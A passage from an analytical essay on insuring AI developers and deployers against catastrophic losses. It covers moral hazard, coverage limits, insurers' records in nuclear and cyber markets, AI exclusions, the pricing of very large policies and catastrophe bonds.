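Zeckhauser calls this distribution distortion. The deductible encourages it because the company pays the same first 200 whether the leak is moderate or disastrous. Managers may have a similar incentive even without insurance, since being fired is the same penalty whether they lose $100 million or $200 million.

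One remedy is to reverse the usual contract, so that the insurer pays the first part of a loss and the customer bears the rest. If the policy paid only the first 300 of a leak, the company would have a 20 percent chance of losing 700, an expected cost of 140, which is enough to make it clean up. In two numerical examples, Zeckhauser found that the best policy with a cap on the insurer's payments was better for the customer than the best policy with a deductible, though other numbers can reverse the result.

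He also considers charging the customer a tiny share of every cost, such as 0.1 percent. If those costs included the clean-up, the company would compare 0.1 with an expected 0.2 and make the right choice. But with so little at stake, it would have no reason to make any effort the insurer didn't pay for.

A developer has much the same choice when it finds weak evidence that a nearly finished model is dangerous. Delaying the release is sure to cost money, which a liability policy would not cover. Releasing the model will probably cost nothing, but it might cause a catastrophe that the policy would partly pay for.

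Zeckhauser's analysis is more encouraging for deployers. If one house burns down, the owner may have been careless, but if the whole neighbourhood burns, the cause was probably outside any owner's control. He concludes that, where moral hazard is serious, insurance should pay more when many people suffer the same loss. A faulty model that harms thousands of deployers at once is a similar case. However, a sublimit on shared losses reduces each customer's payout in those cases.

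### When the loss exceeds the limit

A developer's ordinary liability policy already has the cap that Zeckhauser recommends, because the developer must pay any losses above the limit. But the developer can't pay more than it owns. The table shows what happens if a developer with $2 billion of assets causes losses of different sizes, with and without a $1 billion policy, ignoring premiums and deductibles.

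| Loss | Developer pays without cover | Developer pays with cover | Victims receive without cover | Victims receive with cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |

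If the loss is $10 billion, the developer loses everything with or without the policy, so the policy gives it no reason to be less careful about a catastrophe that large. Moral hazard is greater for smaller catastrophes. If the loss is $2.5 billion, the policy saves the developer only $500 million directly, but it also prevents bankruptcy. The owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its assets, so protecting them from bankruptcy weakens their motive to be careful.

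A richer developer would pay much more of a large loss. A developer with $200 billion would pay all of a $10 billion catastrophe without the policy and $9 billion with it, so the policy would remove only a tenth of its financial incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but plausible that it would bankrupt many start-ups. Those judgements date from 2025, and the leading start-ups have since become several times larger.

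Insurance may not make firms much less careful about the largest losses, but it also does little to make them more careful. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company has no financial reason to prevent further harm once the damages exceed both its assets and any plausible policy. Weil (2026) accepts in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that a large enough catastrophe would exhaust the insurer's capital too, so the most extreme risks would hardly affect the premium.

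Weil, a law professor, proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that nearly happened. He also argues that the precautions against insurable losses, such as better security and containment, are largely the same ones that prevent uninsurable catastrophes. This is plausible for model theft, but distribution distortion gives some reason to doubt it. A developer could prevent many small failures, earn a lower premium, and then rely on the model for work in which a rare failure would be far worse.

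### When insurers have reduced harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* compares industries in which insurers made customers safer with industries in which they failed to do so. Its author, Cristian Trout, was also lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up. Trout (2026) states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he completed the research before joining AIUC and that AIUC did not fund it.

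Trout reasons that if companies already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse. Insurance can reduce harm only if companies would be too careless even without it, and only if insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He therefore looks first for reasons companies might take too little care, and then for conditions under which insurers act to increase it.

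Nuclear power is his main example of success. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers who inspect and rate each plant, and it can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. The ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports. The industry's own mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, requires plant operators to join a safety institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. But the operators already had liability cover from the pool before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they set up the mutual and the institute only afterwards.

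Insurance seems to have reduced harm from catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but it may have increased small, frequent pollution incidents. Insurers did badly at preventing harm from asbestos because claims came decades after the exposure, too late for higher premiums to change what companies had done. Some insurers that covered employers against workplace lawsuits mainly taught them how to avoid being sued.

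Trout concludes from cases like these that insurers do most to reduce harm when they have a few large customers and face potentially catastrophic losses, since they can't wait to learn about the risk from claims. It also helps if the insurer is a specialist or a mutual and has few competitors who could copy its safety research. Liability should be clear and preferably not depend on proving negligence, because otherwise the insurer may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to prevent accidents.

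The comparison helps identify what can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how much insurers help. Trout doesn't try to measure the effects, and he acknowledges that few studies can show what would have happened without insurance. In nuclear power, for instance, it is hard to separate the insurers' contribution from the regulator's.

Frontier AI meets several of his conditions. He thinks developers take too little care because they are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits rivals, and young companies tend to be overconfident. Each developer also has an incentive to let the others protect the industry's reputation. He recommends that governments require a few frontier developers to buy large policies for specified catastrophes, preferably from a mutual insurer and never from captive insurers they own.

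Trout accepts that pooling isn't very effective for such risks and values the mutual mainly for its oversight. But this oversight could be harder to arrange than it was for nuclear power. Most of the utilities that owned reactors in 1979 served separate regions, while AI developers would have to let an insurer partly controlled by their direct competitors inspect their work.

### The record of cyber insurers

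Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers have had little success improving their customers' computer security in more than twenty years. Insurers usually assessed customers with long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its defences. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security might pay the same premium as before.

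Insurers also lacked good evidence about which defences worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the record so that nobody could use them in court. This reduced the customer's liability, but it also prevented the insurer from learning what had failed. Competition also discouraged more thorough inspections, because an insurer that asked for one risked losing the customer to a competitor that only sent a form.

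Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on certain requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity, because a company that deploys more AI pays more.

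Neither side has a controlled comparison of security with and without insurance. Trout's evidence that cyber cover is profitable shows that insurers charge enough overall, and perhaps that they exclude the worst losses. It doesn't show that their customers became safer. Schwarcz and Wolff better explain why the early market failed to reward good security. The newer requirements suggest that insurers can raise minimum standards even when they can't price each customer's risk accurately.

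The cyber record is a better guide for insuring deployers than for insuring frontier developers. A mid-sized company might pay $15,000 a year for cyber cover, so a $10,000 inspection would use up most of the premium. For a developer with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 billion claim, a $1 million inspection would pay for itself if it cut that chance to 0.9 percent. Insurers can afford to examine a frontier developer closely, if it gives them access and they know what to look for.

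### What an insurer could check

Weil suggests basing premiums on facts about a developer that are easy to establish: the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deploys its models. A new frontier training run, unexpected capabilities or a decision to release a model's weights would lead the insurer to reassess the risk. Releasing the weights matters especially because anyone can then run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't later add safeguards or withdraw it.

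Evaluations are more useful than a questionnaire because an insurer can hire its own testers to try to make the model misbehave. But a model that passes a test may still fail in use, and a discount for passing gives the developer a reason to train for the test. Who pays the testers also matters. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed auditors. Weil objects that auditors whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. He would have insurers choose the auditors, since insurers lose money if the assessment is wrong.

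That incentive is weaker for rare events. An underwriter who ignores a catastrophe with a 1 percent annual chance will probably see no claim for ten years, and may have changed jobs by then. The evaluators may also have ties to insurers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on the board of the evaluator METR.

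An insurer could check security controls by scanning systems, inspecting access records and hiring people to attempt a break-in. It would also need to see how the developer isolates models during testing, because the break-ins of summer 2026 happened before any loss that would appear in a customer's deployment record. The insurer could use those incidents in setting premiums even if they cost little. Zeckhauser argues that people can often learn more from a disaster about the probability of another than about its likely size. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center killed few people, but it showed that a fairly unsophisticated group could build a huge bomb.

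Training decisions are the hardest to check. The insurer would want to know what behaviour the developer rewarded, which warnings its staff raised and why managers overruled them. Developers treat much of this as secret, and most of the people able to judge it work for them or their competitors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Insurers can compare these reports with a developer's answers, but the Act doesn't give them a right to inspect the developer's work.

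### Attackers and competitors

Even a developer that follows every condition of its insurance policy can't control everyone who uses its models. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* that lawsuits are unlikely to deter terrorists, since courts could recover little from them. A policy can only require the developer to make misuse harder, for example by screening users and monitoring their requests. Attackers will look for ways around those safeguards, so a condition that works at first may stop working within a year.

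Insurance may also attract kidnappers and ransomware attackers, because insured victims are more likely to pay. This should matter less for most AI misuse. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon doesn't benefit from the developer's insurance, although a thief who stole the model and demanded a ransom might benefit.

Competition is probably a greater obstacle to changing developers' behaviour. The stand-alone $1 billion policy has a pure premium of $10 million and a capital charge of about $100 million. Precautions that halve the chance of a claim reduce the pure premium by $5 million, but a prudent insurer still needs nearly $1 billion of capital, so the discount is less than 5 percent of the price. If the precautions delayed a new model by a month, a developer could easily lose far more in sales than it saved on insurance.

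Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash ready for a major accident. If he is right, insurance adds little moral hazard, because the prospect of liability wasn't restraining them much anyway. But it also means that modest premium discounts won't make them more careful. An insurer would have more influence if it could refuse cover altogether, but only if the law, lenders or customers required the developer to be insured.

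For deployers, moral hazard looks manageable, since insurers can set minimum standards for the precautions that deployers control. For frontier developers, it is not yet manageable but could become so. An insurer would need access to internal tests and security, prompt notice of important training decisions, and the power to withdraw cover if a developer ignored its warnings. Trout and Weil propose much of this, but neither describes an insurer that already has such access to a frontier developer. Until an insurer has that access, its best protection is a coverage limit that is small compared with the developer's own wealth. Such a limit preserves most of the developer's incentive to be careful but adds little to what victims could recover.

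## What insurers offer, exclude and charge

Insurers already keep their limits on AI cover low, as the insurability criteria would lead one to expect. When Jia and colleagues rated generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria in October 2025, they judged that it violated three of them under traditional insurance models: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. (A summary in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) at one point gives loss frequency in place of average loss, but the original is clear.)

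Jia and colleagues worry about the maximum loss because faulty or malicious AI-written code could disrupt services on a huge scale, and a malfunction in an AI system used for diagnosis or treatment could harm many patients. They expect a high average loss because a single incident can bring regulatory fines and damage a firm's reputation. They also expect information problems because insurers will struggle to check how customers look after their AI systems, and customers with cover may neglect them.

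A low policy limit removes much of the insurer's problem with very large losses, so Jia and colleagues expect insurers to avoid high limits, as they did in the early days of cyber insurance. An insurer also loses less when it mistakes a careless customer for a careful one, though the limit doesn't help it tell them apart.

Independence of losses, the main concern of pooling theory, falls under randomness of loss, which Jia and colleagues rated as a less serious problem than the three violations. They still warn that generative AI losses are more correlated than insurers are used to and may affect several kinds of insurance at once.

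The ratings apply to ordinary businesses that use generative AI. Jia and colleagues set aside harms to society such as election deepfakes, and they did not consider a pandemic or a loss of control. A frontier developer's catastrophe policy would surely rate worse on maximum loss. It might rate better on information asymmetry, because an insurer with one very large customer can afford to inspect that customer.

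### What businesses say they would pay

For the same report, the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make or influence their firms' insurance decisions, 100 in each of the six largest insurance markets. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI risks. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more than they now pay for insurance to get it, though fewer than 40 percent of the smallest firms would.

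Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. The question was hypothetical. Everyone in the sample already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within the previous three years, so the survey left out the firms least likely to want a policy. Eling, Jia and Wang (2025), in *Insights*, add that many respondents admitted their firms did not understand generative AI risks well.

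Even if firms really would pay 10 percent more for insurance, the extra money would not buy much protection against a catastrophe that hits many of them at once. In Gen Re's hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 cyber policies, the capital needed to survive an attack on 4,000 customers would cost about $79,000 per policy each year at the full $2 million limits, or $3,000 with a $100,000 sublimit. A firm that now spends $200,000 a year on all its insurance would have an extra $20,000, enough to pay the $3,000 but far short of the $79,000.

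Firms that used generative AI often, or had suffered a severe failure, were more interested in insurance. Frequent minor failures had no such effect. Jia and colleagues see a hint of adverse selection in this, but the evidence is weak because an insurer can ask about both AI use and severe failures and set the premium accordingly. The survey does not show whether firms also know of risks they would hide from an insurer.

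More than 60 percent of the medium-sized and larger firms believed their existing insurance covered generative AI. Many of them were probably relying on silent cover, which insurers have since begun to remove.

### Cover, exclusion and silence

Romanosky and Robinson of RAND examined the policy wordings that insurers had filed with US state regulators. According to Hinton, they divided the market into insurers that exclude AI losses, insurers that expressly cover them, and insurers whose policies do neither. The third group is the largest, though Romanosky and Robinson identified it by elimination, and an insurer may address AI explicitly in its liability policies but not in its cyber policies. They found no stand-alone AI policy in the admitted market, where state regulators oversee policy wordings. Specialists such as Armilla and AIUC sell such policies outside that market.

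Leung and colleagues listed 55 AI threats that can lead to a loss, ranging from invented answers to hijacked agents, and 26 insurance items: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six ordinary kinds of insurance and six exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs of threat and item, three people independently judged from public material whether the item covers the threat, excludes it, leaves the matter unclear or does not address it.

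Leung and colleagues conclude that insurers are sorting AI risks by type instead of accepting or rejecting AI as a whole. Munich Re concentrates on models whose performance deteriorates, Armilla on invented answers and wider liability, and Coalition on deepfakes. A few risks fall outside conventional private insurance. One is a company deliberately exaggerating its AI abilities, which insurers treat like any other intentional act. Another is an AI system that can read private data, take in untrusted content and send messages out. This combination is so easy to exploit that Leung and colleagues want better security before anyone insures it. They regard only the failure of a widely shared foundation model as a new kind of insurance problem.

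The study is less informative about catastrophes than its size suggests. Only one of the 55 threats is in its category for systemic failures. Leung and colleagues also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and they call the result an upper bound because the contract may be narrower. The coding also leaves out policy limits, so a policy that pays up to $1 million counts the same as one that pays up to $50 million.

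AI exclusions are spreading. ISO, which writes standard wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI on 1 January 2026. With one of these, a general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. By July, more insurers were applying to use ISO's exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April.

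For catastrophes, the loss of bodily injury cover matters most. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims would sue the developer over deaths and injuries, and the developer would normally turn to its general liability policy. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further than ISO and proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover because a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved.

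An insurer might get an exclusion approved and never use it. AIG obtained approval for its exclusion but says it has no current plans to apply it. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of US property and casualty policies, but Romanosky and Robinson have no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. Counting exclusions could also miss some lost cover because, as the law firm Fenwick warns, insurers can narrow a policy through its definitions, basic wording or application questions.

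CSIS also illustrates the industry's retreat with a table that is poor evidence for it. The table covers 14 AI risks and eight kinds of insurance, and 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. Jia and colleagues adapted it from a 2023 fact sheet by the insurance broker Aon, so the underlying analysis predates the current exclusions. Many of the excluded combinations also have nothing to do with AI. For example, an employment policy would not pay for patent infringement even if a person had committed it.

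### How much cover exists

Some insurers have become more willing to cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and bases its price on a model's error rate. In June 2026 the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

The amounts are small, however. CSIS puts the top limit for specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought more, up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only the smallest catastrophes. Trout and colleagues class losses as societal in scale from $50 billion, and $300 million is 0.6 percent of that.

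Deployers cannot expect developers to cover the losses that insurers don't. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million through a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, from which OpenAI, Anthropic and others promise to protect customers.

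Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's policy, told the Financial Times that the industry did not yet have enough capacity for model providers. He said insurers could not afford a mistake by one provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. That risk explains low limits for deployers better than low limits for developers, because each developer's policy has a single limit. Unless the insurer also covers many of the developer's customers, the shortage of cover for developers probably has more to do with the size of possible claims and the difficulty of estimating them.

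### Anthropic's warning to investors

In the prospectus for its first public share offering, filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

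Investors or a government could supply the missing capacity, but an insurer that does not understand a developer's safeguards has to hire people who do.

Anthropic buys insurance rather than selling it, so its warning is weaker evidence than an insurer's refusal would be. Companies that sell shares also have a legal motive to list every serious risk, because investors may sue over any they leave out.

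Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), and Semafor reports that part of the money would come from the company's own funds. Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear someone else's losses. An insurer that covered those promises would need its own cap, since one fault might lead many customers to invoke them at once.

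### What a refusal proves

An AI exclusion in a standard policy mostly shows that the insurer does not want to cover a risk it has not charged for. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re observed in February 2026 that general liability insurers were not modelling, underwriting or pricing AI risks. An exclusion may also lead to separate cover, as it did when insurers removed cyber losses from ordinary policies and then sold cyber policies. But CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

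A refusal to sell separate cover is stronger evidence, but still ambiguous. The insurer may be unable to estimate the risk, may know that nobody will pay the price its estimate implies, or may have no staff who understand AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market and concluded that most of their answers reflected opinion rather than data, partly because insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI. Insurers' reluctance is therefore better evidence of gaps in their knowledge than of how dangerous AI is.

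Refusals can also be temporary. According to CSIS, private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price utilities could afford until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. They later learned to price their limited share of the risk well.

The sale of a policy does not prove that a risk is insurable, because an insurer that charged too little for a rare catastrophe would probably still go years without a claim.

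The best test of insurability would be for a rich developer to ask for a capped policy against a named catastrophe and see whether insurers refused at any premium. The reports about OpenAI come closest, but they do not state the premium the company was willing to pay.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, American scholars of tort law, argued in 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI are exaggerated. Their argument fits the market for everyday losses, where insurers already sell cover for invented answers, deepfakes and failing models, and can limit their exposure to the rest. It is harder to assess for catastrophes, because nobody is known to sell cover on the necessary scale.

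Insurability also depends on liability law. Many tort scholars think AI systems are too opaque for victims to prove negligence. They would hold commercial distributors liable without proof of fault and rely on liability insurance to compensate victims. Mark Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that mainstream tort theory is biased towards this rule, according to the abstract on LexBlog.

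The liability rule directly affects premiums. Suppose a $1 billion catastrophe has a 1 percent annual chance, and the victims would win one case in five if they had to prove negligence. The pure premium is $2 million. If the developer is liable regardless of fault, it rises to $10 million. Strict liability makes the victims more likely to be paid, but the developer may find it harder to buy the policy.

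### What $10 billion of cover would cost

Even if insurers were willing to sell catastrophe cover, developers might not be able to afford it. Suppose a developer wants a limit of $10 billion, more than 30 times what OpenAI reportedly has. If the annual chance of a full claim is 0.1 percent, expected claims are $10 million a year, and if it is 1 percent, they are $100 million. An insurer with no other business would also need about $10 billion of capital. If investors want 8 percent a year for providing it, that adds $800 million. These are the prices before expenses for three sizes of policy:

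| Limit | Annual chance of a full claim | Expected claims | Capital charge | Price | Price relative to Anthropic's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million | $800 million | $810 million | 2.5% |
| $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | $800 million | $900 million | 2.8% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | $8 billion | $8.1 billion | 25% |
| $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion | $8 billion | $9 billion | 28% |
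| $1 trillion | 0.1% | $1 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | 2.5 times |
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | $80 billion | $90 billion | 2.8 times |

The shares in the last column are based on annual revenue of $32.6 billion, twice the $16.3 billion that EconoTimes gives for the first half of 2026. Anthropic has kept growing since, so the shares would now be lower.

A tenfold rise in the probability increases the price of a stand-alone policy by only 11 percent, because nearly all of the price is the capital charge. Disagreement among forecasters therefore hardly affects the price, as long as they all put the probability at 1 percent or less.

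A $10 billion policy looks affordable for a leading developer, but it would be very large for this market. Jia and colleagues cite a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance of every kind could be worth $4.7 billion worldwide by 2032. The premium for one $10 billion policy at these prices would be nearly a fifth of that.

The $100 billion limit matches AIUC's estimate of the direct damage from an AI catastrophe, reported in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. A developer could perhaps pay a quarter of its revenue for cover that large, but few would if their competitors did not.

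For $1 trillion of cover, the premium would be more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue, and the insurer might not be able to raise the capital at any price. Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The insurer would need about seven times as much, from investors who could hope for only a modest return.

### Spreading the capital charge

The prices in the table assume an insurer that covers nothing else. An insurer could instead cover ten unrelated catastrophes, each with a $10 billion limit and a 1 percent annual chance. The chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.4 percent, so $10 billion of capital is enough in at least 199 years out of 200. Each customer then pays $80 million for a tenth of the capital, and the price falls from $900 million to $180 million. If each catastrophe had a 0.1 percent chance, about 100 customers could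 share the same capital, and the price would be $18 million.

Ten AI developers could not form such a group, because one legal ruling or one technical weakness might lead to claims against all of them. In the extreme case, where all ten policies always paid out together, the insurer would need $100 billion of capital and would again charge each developer $800 million. The other nine risks would have to be events unrelated to AI, such as natural disasters.

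Large reinsurers already hold portfolios like that, and several could each cover part of one developer's policy. CSIS notes that a single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover in established lines such as property insurance. The $900 million price is therefore probably too high for the first $10 billion of AI cover, once reinsurers are willing to take part. Diversification would help much less with a $1 trillion limit, because hardly any other insured risks of that size exist to combine it with.

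A government can avoid most of the capital charge because it can borrow after a disaster instead of holding money in advance. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal layer of cover, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. But an AI failure could start or spread almost anywhere, whereas a nuclear accident happens at one of roughly a hundred known reactors. Taxpayers would bear the risk unless the government charged developers for it.

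### Affordable, but worth buying?

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $900 million would be about 12 percent of a year's cash flow. The company could pay that, but it could also bear a $10 billion loss itself. However, it has committed roughly $800 billion to future computing.

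Weitzman's utility function gives a rough estimate of what cover is worth to companies of different sizes. With η at 2, a company with $131 billion would pay at most about $108 million to remove a 1 percent annual chance of losing $10 billion. That is less than the diversified price of $180 million and far less than the stand-alone price of $900 million. A company with $12 billion would pay up to $570 million. A company with $11 billion would pay up to $1 billion, because the loss would take nearly everything it had.

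At $900 million, the policy would appeal only to companies with between $10 billion and about $11 billion. At $180 million, the upper limit would rise to about $22 billion. Companies with less than $10 billion would have less reason to buy it because bankruptcy would spare them part of the loss.

These figures assume that a company avoids risk as a cautious person would. Shareholders who own many other companies may care less about one firm's losses and so be willing to pay less for insurance, while lenders or customers may insist on it. The pattern still fits Kousky and Cooke's finding. *Explaining the Failure to Insure Catastrophic Risks* (2012) showed that the premium an insurer must charge to stay solvent after a catastrophe can exceed what a rational buyer would pay.

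A developer's willingness to pay for insurance also leaves out most of the benefit to victims. A developer has little reason to buy insurance that would mainly cover harm beyond what the developer itself could pay, unless the law requires it.

### Catastrophe bonds

The AI catastrophe bonds that Trout and colleagues proposed in 2026 would raise capital from outside the insurance industry. Investors would put, say, $10 billion into an account that holds safe securities. They would receive the interest plus a regular payment from the developer or insurer buying the protection. If the specified disaster happened before the bond expired, the money in the account would pay for it. Otherwise, the investors would get it back.

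A bond can be cheaper than a policy because each investor may hold only a small part of it among many other assets. Suppose the annual chance of the disaster is 1 percent, and investors accept 4 percent a year on top of their expected losses. The protection then costs $500 million a year, compared with $900 million from the stand-alone insurer. The money is already in the account, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent when the claims arrive.

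The price would also give some information about the risk. Investors who accept a return 5 percentage points above the safe rate presumably believe that their annual chance of losing everything is below 5 percent. That is only an upper bound, but unlike survey forecasters, these investors would lose money if they were wrong.

It is harder to decide when an AI bond should pay than when a hurricane bond should, because a hurricane bond's payout can depend on measured wind speed. If an AI bond covered any cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage, investors could verify the loss but would also be insuring attacks that had nothing to do with AI. If it covered only attacks in which one developer's model played an essential part, investigators might argue about the cause for years while the money stayed in the account. Investors would also need to know how careful the developer was, so bonds do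 not remove information asymmetry.

An AI catastrophe might also make AI companies' shares fall sharply, and many of the bond's investors would own those shares. They would then lose on both at once, which investors in hurricane bonds usually don't, so they would want a higher return. If they asked for 8 percent above their expected losses instead of 4, the bond would cost $900 million a year, the same as the stand-alone policy.
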